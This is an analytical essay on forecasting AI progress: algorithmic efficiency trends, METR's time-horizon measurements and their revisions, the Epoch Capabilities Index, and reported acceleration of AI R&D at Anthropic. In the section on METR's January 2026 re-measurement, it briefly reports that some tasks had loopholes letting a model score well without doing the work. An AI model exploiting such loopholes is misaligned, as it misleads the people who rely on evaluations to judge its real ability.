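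Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew from a factor of 7.9 at an easy loss target to 29 at a harder one. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a factor of about 77. By contrast, improvements made to Transformers after 2017 saved about the same share of compute at every size.

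For a model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" scaling rule, which led developers to train smaller models on more data, contributed another factor of 3.7, and all other improvements contributed 2.6. These multiply to an estimated total of 3,360, and the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For models trained with only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as small as 20-fold.

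This makes the measured rate depend on both the period and the size of model. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls as C^−a for an old design and as C^−b for a new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. To match a new model trained with C, the old design needs more compute by a factor proportional to

C^(b/a − 1)

This factor grows whenever C grows, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. But it is always about twice that of ordinary Transformers, so it doesn't grow at all when they are the baseline.

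The total gain also depends on the period measured. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 3,360-fold gain for 2012 to 2023 with Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain, a gap of 6.5 times, but the larger figure covers only 2014 to 2023. If the compute required had halved every eight months over the full eleven years, the gain would be more than 90,000-fold and the gap nearly 30 times. Annual rates avoid this problem. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction implies an efficiency gain of about 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.8 times for an eight-month halving time.

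The reconstruction relies on a long extrapolation from small models. It is sensitive to how well LSTMs scale, and researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers. If better-tuned LSTMs scaled well, the Transformer's advantage would shrink.

It also leaves out better training data, which may account for part of the gap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved 44-fold in six years, so the compute needed for the same performance halved every 13 months. That is slower than the 8.4-month estimate, as expected at a small scale if the largest gains depend on scale.

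### Choosing a yardstick for a forecast

A forecaster can measure algorithmic progress against any baseline, provided the growth rate and the target use the same one. A gain of 63% a year over LSTMs, with compute growing about fourfold a year, implies that the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as C^0.35. Effective compute measured against LSTMs therefore grows as C^1.35, so it rises a million-fold when actual compute rises about 28,000-fold. If actual compute grows 4.5-fold a year, this takes 6.8 years. If the target is instead a million times the effective compute of today's Transformers, and nobody finds better algorithms, actual compute must itself rise a million-fold, which takes 9.2 years. Using the growth rate measured against LSTMs for this target would put the date 2.4 years too early.

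The same issue affects forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace while computing hardware stays nearly fixed. Past rates of efficiency improvement may be too high for such a forecast, because growing compute made some of the improvements more valuable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but expects the effect to be small at AI companies. These companies probably compare new algorithms with recent ones, so compute has little time to grow between the two.

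Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, a gain of 3.3 times. If the company had trained a model with the new algorithms and 10^25 FLOP, matching it with the old algorithms would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5 times. In this example, the correction removes about a quarter of the year's doublings, much less than the difference between using an LSTM and using a Transformer as the yardstick. Measuring the correction in practice requires internal data, which Davidson asks companies to publish.

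### Algorithmic progress in 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The evidence includes the modest training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which stayed within 10^26 FLOP even with reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback on their attempts. The commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

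If capabilities rose quickly while compute grew slowly, more compute cannot explain most of the gain. But Kaplan's statement gives no efficiency rate, and much of the progress came after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A measure of pretraining alone would show almost no progress among these three models.

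OpenAI's pretraining loss has the opposite pattern, with a long period of slow improvement followed by much faster improvement. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the loss of OpenAI's models, measured as log-perplexity. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a breakpoint in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Because loss depends on both compute and algorithms, this sevenfold increase in slope can't be attributed to algorithmic progress alone.

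The new rate of improvement may not last either. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the improvement is closer to a one-time jump, and a forecaster who extended the new slope would be mistaking that jump for a permanent rate. The data are also open to some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the improvement is probably real but notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

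### Effective compute and a target a million times higher

To combine the two trends, a forecaster adds their rates in doublings per year. If T_C is the doubling time of training compute and T_A is the halving time of the compute needed for fixed performance, the doubling time of effective compute is

T = 1 / (1/T_C + 1/T_A)

Compute that grows by a factor of 4.5 each year doubles every 5.5 months. Reaching a target a million times higher takes 19.9 doublings. The table counts these doublings from December 2026.

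| Efficiency estimate | Halving time (months) | Effective compute doubles every (months) | Years to a million-fold increase | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | – | 5.5 | 9.2 | early 2036 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 | 4.1 | 6.8 | autumn 2033 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 8 | 3.3 | 5.4 | spring 2032 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 4.6 | 2.5 | 4.2 | early 2031 |

The three efficiency estimates give dates 2.6 years apart, although the fastest rate is more than three times the slowest. The gap is narrower because all three forecasts use the same growth in compute, which supplies a large share of the doublings. The uncertainty within a single estimate can be just as large. The 95% interval from the 2024 study gives 4.1 to 6.6 years, and the full range from the 2025 study gives 2.6 to 9.2 years.

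These calculations assume that algorithms would improve at the same rate even if compute grew more slowly. Suppose compute growth falls to 2.1 times a year, which is half as many doublings a year as before. If efficiency still doubles every eight months, the million-fold increase takes 7.7 years instead of 5.4. If all of the efficiency gain depends on growing scale, efficiency growth also halves, and the increase takes 10.9 years. The actual time is probably between the two, since some improvements work equally well at every scale.

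## METR's time horizons: one dataset, three starting years

METR's time horizon measures what AI systems can do, while training compute and effective compute measure what developers put into them. The time horizon record begins with GPT-2 in 2019 and is much shorter than the compute records. METR publishes doubling times for trends starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024. All three use the same measure and overlapping sets of models, so comparing them isolates the effect of the starting year better than comparing compute trends, where the selection of systems often changed along with the time window.

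### From task times to a trend line

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, all scored by a program. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 are mainly software tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. In a typical one-hour task, the person or model has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it.

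METR then pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean. The 2025 paper used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The professionals get the same instructions as the AI models and know nothing else about the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by someone who already knows the code.

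Each model also attempts the tasks, now usually six times each. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which relates a model's probability of success p to the task length t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here α reflects the model's ability and β is the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the logarithm of the time horizon is α/β. Horizons at 80% success are roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%, which implies a β of about 0.6. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by almost half, so a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% succeeds at about 86% of half-hour tasks.

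These percentages are averages over many tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original measurements, but it doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. Among tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons. Nothing in the method forces the points onto a line, so the exponential growth is an empirical result.

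### The trend in 2025

The first published trend, from March 2025, covered 13 frontier models and had a doubling time of about seven months. Kwa and colleagues extended it and expected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031.

At that time, starting the trend in 2023 instead of 2019 made little difference. When Kwa and colleagues left out the very short tasks, which they had written to measure early models, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. Growth since 2024 looked faster, but that estimate came from only six models.

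By August 2025, with more models to compare, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. By these estimates, progress was only slightly faster in 2024 than in earlier years, and most of the speed-up came in 2025. But a single year's rate depends heavily on one or two record-setting models, so these figures are weak evidence about when the trend changed. A formal test for a break in the trend in 2024 needs the whole series.

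### The January 2026 re-measurement

In January 2026 METR replaced the original version of its measurements (TH1) with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). The table gives METR's doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them, and the yearly growth implied by the TH1.1 doubling times.

| Starting year | TH1 doubling time | TH1.1 doubling time | Growth per year (TH1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
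| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5, with TH1 values before 2023 | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17× |

Moving the starting year from 2019 to 2023 now shortens the doubling time by a third, compared with only 16% in TH1. Much of the difference between the two doubling times therefore appeared when METR changed the tasks.

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, because few tasks were still too hard for the best models.

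METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because re-measuring them would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Other models were no longer available or had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Unlike the 2023 and 2024 lines, the TH1.1 line from 2019 therefore combines old measurements of the three earliest models with new measurements of the later ones.

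The re-measurement lowered the early values in the recent windows and raised the late ones.

| Model | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5 was released 29 months after the first GPT-4. Between the two models, the time horizon doubled 4.7 times by the old values and 5.9 times by the new ones, which shortens the doubling time from 6.2 months to 4.9. The new values hardly changed the doubling time for the whole period since 2019, but METR found that they fit a straight line slightly less well than the old ones.

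METR also moved its tests to different software, Inspect, but this explains little of the change. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons with the old software and with Inspect. The move cannot explain why the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell, because METR had measured that version on the new tasks with the old software before the model was withdrawn.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it has no rigid rule for selecting them. The new doubling time since 2023, 130.8 days, is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks, so we would expect a smaller change than the interval allows. The intervals come from resampling tasks and test runs, so they do not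 cover the uncertainty from having few models, which is greatest for the 2024 start.

### Dates for a work-month and a work-year

Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had the longest horizon in the January measurements, at 320 minutes. A work-month of 167 hours is 5.0 doublings above that, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 8.6. Multiplying these by the TH1.1 doubling times gives the following dates.

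| Starting year | One work-month | One work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| 2023 | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2024 | February 2027 | December 2027 |

Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 brings the forecast date for a work-month time horizon forward by almost 18 months, and the date for a work-year horizon forward by two and a half years. The 2024 trend reaches a work-year before the 2019 trend reaches a work-month. The gap would be wider for AGI, which lies beyond both targets.

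The task set has a smaller effect on these dates. With the TH1 doubling times and the TH1 horizon for Opus 4.5, the work-month date is March 2028 for a 2023 start and June 2027 for a 2024 start. The new tasks brought the date forward by about six months for the 2023 start and about four months for the 2024 start. They changed the date for a 2019 start by less than a month.

Uncertainty in each estimate also affects the dates. For the 2023 start, the interval for the doubling time gives work-month dates from May 2027 to February 2028. The horizon of Opus 4.5 also has an interval, from 170 to 729 minutes. At the same doubling time, the low end would delay the date by four months and the high end would bring it forward by five. METR gives no interval for the 2024 doubling time, so the February 2027 date looks more precise than it is.

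A forecaster who always started the trend line in 2019 would still have changed the forecast a good deal during 2025. Extrapolating from o1 at the 2025 paper's rate gives a one-month horizon in autumn 2029. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 with the January doubling time gives a date about 14 months earlier. About a quarter of that change comes from the shorter doubling time, and the rest comes from Opus 4.5 having a longer horizon than the old trend predicted. Growth from o1 at the old rate would have produced a horizon of about two hours by November 2025, but METR measured more than five.

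### Checking the three trends against 2026

New models should eventually show which doubling time best describes current growth. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 5.3 hours. The 2019 trend predicts growth to 7.0 hours over that period, the 2023 trend to 8.0 and the 2024 trend to 9.7. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, closest to the 2024 trend's prediction. But *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a wide interval for that estimate, which includes all three predictions.

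The predictions diverge over time. By 20 November 2026 they are 19 hours for the 2019 start, 36 for the 2023 start and 90 for the 2024 start. A good measurement could easily distinguish these, but all three are above 16 hours, where METR considers its TH1.1 measurements unreliable. METR added that warning on 8 May 2026, when it published an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, had already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated and said longer tasks were needed.

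When a model completes almost every task in the suite, its time horizon is hard to estimate because few failures remain to determine where the curve crosses 50%, and each flawed or unusual task has a large influence. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 that had affected its measurements, so later values are not strictly comparable with those in the January table.

### Errors in the human times

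METR measures a model's time horizon by how long tasks take people, so errors in the human times carry over to the models' horizons. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the TH1.1 tasks have no usable human timings and use an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for long tasks, since METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

These errors appear to affect the horizons more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. For a 2019 start, a 10% change moves the work-month date by about three months, much less than the 18 months between the dates forecast from the 2019 and 2024 starts.

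The horizons themselves changed more. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for a long time and failed. Including failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which brings the work-month date forward by one to four months, depending on the trend. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings. That would move the date by three and a half months on the 2024 trend and eight months on the 2019 trend.

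The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR estimates, and the true trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Kwa and colleagues raised a related problem with SWE-bench Verified, another set of software tasks, on which horizons doubled even faster. They suspected that its time estimates were too low for the easiest tasks, which would make early models look weaker and growth look faster.

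The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts AI success well over the whole range of tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty rise with task length along a flexible curve, rather than the straight line METR assumes, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

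This seems to cast doubt on windows that start in 2023 or 2024, when the best models had horizons in that range. But the same analysis suggests that the problem affects the units of METR's line more than its slope. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's straight-line assumption may smooth over the flat stretch, so the published trend may follow general ability on these tasks more closely than it follows human time.

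A forecast of a work-month horizon still has to convert ability into hours, but the longest tasks in the data take only about 30 hours, less than a fifth of a work-month. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks must continue the roughly linear relationship found so far. Whatever the starting year, horizons could jump past a work-month if difficulty rises slowly beyond 30 hours, or stall if it rises steeply, even while ability grows at its usual pace.

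### Stricter versions of the target

A forecaster may want AI that can do a month's work with 80% reliability instead of 50%. Since 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, this stricter requirement adds 2.3 doublings to the target. That delays the forecast date by 15 months at the 2019 rate and by seven months at the 2024 rate.

The forecast also depends on whose work sets the target. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's own code to fix the same issues. If the target is a month of a maintainer's work, the time horizon has to double another 2.3 to 4.2 times. The trend line that starts in 2019 then reaches the target between autumn 2029 and autumn 2030, and the one that starts in 2024 reaches it between September 2027 and February 2028. The gap between the two forecasts grows from 18 months to between 26 and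 32 months.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update on public models and the abilities most relevant to AI research and development. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

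The same summary says that task lengths doubled every four months in the original plot, but it gives no starting year. The March 2025 paper found a doubling time of seven months from 2019. In TH1.1, the doubling time is 4.3 months from 2023 and 2.9 months from 2024. A reader who took four months as the doubling time for the whole record would expect a time horizon of one work-month, five doublings above Opus 4.5's, in the summer of 2027. The trend since 2019 puts it in July 2028.

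If a forecaster fits one trend line to horizons from both the new task suite and the older one, the slope will reflect any difference in difficulty between the suites as well as progress in AI, as happened with TH1 and TH1.1. Measuring the same models on both suites would help separate the two effects, but METR can only do this for models it can still run.

METR also tested judgement, which its earlier tasks largely left out. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR staff considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Work on both tasks is hard to check automatically, unlike answers to most coding and mathematics problems.

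The difference may come from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can quickly check whether an answer is right, and it has produced large gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. OpenAI reported a similar gap in November 2026, with its models doing worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret that gap.

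Forecasts depend on whether AI's judgement is improving at the same rate as its other skills, but from a lower level, or at a slower rate. If the rate is the same, AI reaches any given level of judgement-heavy work after a fixed delay. The 2025 paper gave some support to the idea that the rates are the same. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, which resemble real work in features such as limited resources or a changing environment, but they improved on these tasks at a similar rate. However, these tasks were scored automatically, so they are a limited guide to work whose quality only an expert can judge.

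The new tests show improvement but cannot yet provide a rate. On evaluation design, METR grades newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecaster whose milestone requires AI to choose research directions as well as write code can extrapolate the coding trend from 2019, 2023 or 2024, but has no comparable record for choosing research directions.

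## Composite capability indices and the accelerations of 2024 and 2025

A single benchmark seldom stays useful long enough to show a trend. When ARC Prize launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70% with the standard one. The useful record is therefore about eight months long. Forecasters cannot extend it backwards, because older models would all score close to zero. Once models reach 100%, the test can no longer distinguish between them.

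### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The capability score that Ho and colleagues used in 2025 to measure algorithmic progress avoids this problem by joining easy and hard benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI publishes a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The method assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how quickly results rise as models improve:

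expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model's benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve as its capability rises. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 gets 12%, one at 140 gets 50%, one at 150 gets 88% and one at 160 gets 98%. Ten points of capability add 38 percentage points in the middle of the curve but only 10 near the top. A harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 160, can distinguish between models that score near the top of the first. Models that have taken both tests make it possible to place the two benchmarks on the same scale.

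Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using existing results for about 200 models. Their method doesn't require a result for every model on every test, or any new testing.

The zero and the unit of the scale are conventions. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted results unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. A score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80, and the index has no meaningful doubling time. Forecasters measure its growth in points a year:

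date = now + (target − current score) / points a year

### The change of slope in 2024

In December 2025 Epoch AI looked for a breakpoint in the index. It fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models since December 2021 that had set a record when they came out. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet and kept the one with the smallest errors.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
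|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the breakpoint | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the breakpoint | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The earlier rate rests on weaker evidence than the later one. Epoch AI normally leaves out models from before 2023 because few benchmarks cover them. It relaxed its rules to get a longer record, but advises caution with these older scores. Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the breakpoint, and four of those six came out between December 2021 and March 2022.

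Progress was also uneven before the breakpoint. The record rose from 109 in December 2021 to 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023, then by less than a point over the following year. The rate of 8 points a year is an average across both periods.

Epoch AI reports that leaving out the older models does not substantially change its conclusions. Its September 2026 analysis, which used only models from 2023 onwards and separated them by type instead of by date, supports this. Record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, gained 6 points a year. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024.

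These two lines do not have to meet, and in September 2024 the line for reasoning models starts nearly 5 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The change therefore looks like both a jump in level and a change in slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same on three of four measures. The December analysis could not represent a jump, which may be why it put the breakpoint in April, five months before the first reasoning models.

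### Thirty more points

Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. The table gives the date when the record would reach 184. This 30-point increase is one and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

| Data that set the rate | Points a year | Date of 184 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to April 2024 | 8 | August 2029 |
| December 2021 to December 2025, one straight line | 11 | August 2028 |
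| April 2024 to December 2025 | 15 | November 2027 |

The old rate gives a date 21 months later than the new one. The two ranges of dates do not overlap, even with the uncertainty in each rate. The old rate reaches 184 in August 2028 at the fast end of its interval, and the new rate reaches it in March 2028 at the slow end of its interval.

The target of 184 is only an illustration, since nobody knows of an ECI score that would mean AGI. A model could do very well on all the benchmarks in the index and still be unable to do many kinds of work. Each extra 30 points in the target adds another 21 months to the gap between the two dates.

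Models released since then fit the faster rate better. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in, and it now puts Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1. Growth of 8 points a year from that score would give 157.5 by 9 June 2026, and growth of 15 would give 161.4. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

### Anthropic since October 2025

In November 2026 METR published evidence of a further acceleration at one company, Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR's researchers interviewed Anthropic's staff and studied internal data that the company provided from mid-August to late October. The researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

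The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a point on the AECI is not the same as a point on the ECI.

METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR estimates that the pace of progress in capabilities generally has roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, while *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as the twelve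 months before October 2025. The difference probably matters little, because Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year on the public ECI over both periods.

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

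### A jump or a new slope

Among Anthropic's models alone, one large jump can explain much of the change. Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, belongs to a family of bigger models than the Opus series. Anthropic placed it 5.8 points above the trend line through its earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about one point above the same line. On this reading, Anthropic got a one-time gain from building a bigger model, and its underlying rate of progress stayed the same.

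A jump in the middle of a short window can look like a steeper slope. Suppose the underlying trend rises by 15 points a year, models come out at regular intervals for a year, and scores jump by an extra 5.8 points halfway through. A straight line fitted to that year has a slope of nearly 24 points a year. A forecaster would measure a speed-up of almost 1.6 times even though the underlying rate had not changed.

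The jump does not fully explain the acceleration once unreleased models are considered. If it did, later models would follow a line parallel to the old one and a few points higher. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support this explanation, but argues that it fails once METR's data on internal models are included. Adding recent internal models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

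There are few internal models, however, and METR does not name them. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and noticed that two of the internal models have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That gap is about three weeks of progress at the new rate of 29 points a year, so the two may be other versions of those public models. dprkay agrees that a jump alone does not fit the data, but finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well.

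Epoch AI's public scores for the Opus series, which leave out the larger family, also suggest a smaller change of slope. The series gained about 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Opus 4.1 in August 2025. It then gained nearly 18 points a year until Opus 5 in July 2026, or 1.4 times the earlier rate. This ratio is rough because each rate depends on only two scores, both uncertain by a few points.

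The choice between these readings greatly affects a forecast. METR's ratio and the new rate of 29 points a year imply an old rate of about 15 points a year. The table starts from Anthropic's current level, which already includes any jump.

| Reading | Points a year from now on | Years to gain 30 points | Years to gain 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old rate | 15 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| A jump and a slope 1.63 times as steep | 25 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
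| A change of slope only | 29 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

If the index jumped by 5.8 points and then kept rising at its old rate, forecast dates move about five months earlier. If the slope changed instead, the date for a further 30-point gain moves about one year earlier, and the date for a 60-point gain nearly two years. Combining a jump with a change of slope gives dates much closer to those from a change of slope alone than to those from a jump alone. Whether the slope changed at all therefore affects the forecast more than whether it increased by a factor of 1.6 or 1.9.

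### Two companies, two dates

Separating the public ECI by company shows that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company's rate roughly doubled once, and the overall record followed whichever company was ahead. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argued after METR's assessment that the acceleration of 2024 and the one since October 2025 do not mean that AI progress has doubled in speed twice.

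The public scores broadly fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until June 2026. Epoch AI fits a single straight line of 14 points a year to the record for all companies since September 2024. That record rose faster from October 2025 to June 2026, at about 18 points a year, but this stretch starts from a model about two points below the line. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of speed within two to three months, so a doubling across the industry in October 2025 should have been visible by the following summer, unless it was confined to unreleased models.

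A forecaster who multiplied the 2024 speed-up by METR's 1.9 would count the same kind of change twice. Starting from 8 points a year, the forecaster would get about 28 points a year for the whole industry, twice the rate Epoch AI measures.

The cause of the acceleration affects how long the new rate will last. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration could come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which gave OpenAI a similar gain a year earlier. OpenAI's rate roughly doubled and then stayed about constant, so under this explanation Anthropic's would too. METR thinks instead that much of the acceleration comes from AI doing AI research, although EconoTimes notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this. If METR is right, better models could speed up research further, and a straight line with the new slope would give dates that are too late.

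Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much help from AI this explanation requires. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which matches simple addition if algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, effective labour has to rise by the square of that factor, so Cotra's rounded range of 2 to 3 implies 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

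Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that the help needed from AI today is perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The calculation shows that the explanation is coherent, but it also means that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at the faster rate. Several forecasters nonetheless moved their dates earlier after the assessment.

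### A scale without a natural unit

All of these comparisons assume that a point near the top of the index stands for as much progress as a point near the bottom. Nothing outside the index guarantees this. The spacing comes from the S-shaped curve, which treats an improvement from 50% to 73% on any one benchmark as equal to one from 88% to 95%. A differently shaped curve could fit the results about as well but stretch some parts of the scale more than others. Models would keep nearly the same order, but a trend that bends on one scale might be straight on another. Intelligence tests have a similar problem, since nobody can show that the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is as large as the one from 130 to 145.

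Critics add that people design benchmarks in response to the models available at the time. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, at about the same time as models trained for those skills. Adding these tests to the index may have given more weight to the strengths of the newest models. Index scores would then have started rising faster even if progress across all kinds of work had stayed steady.

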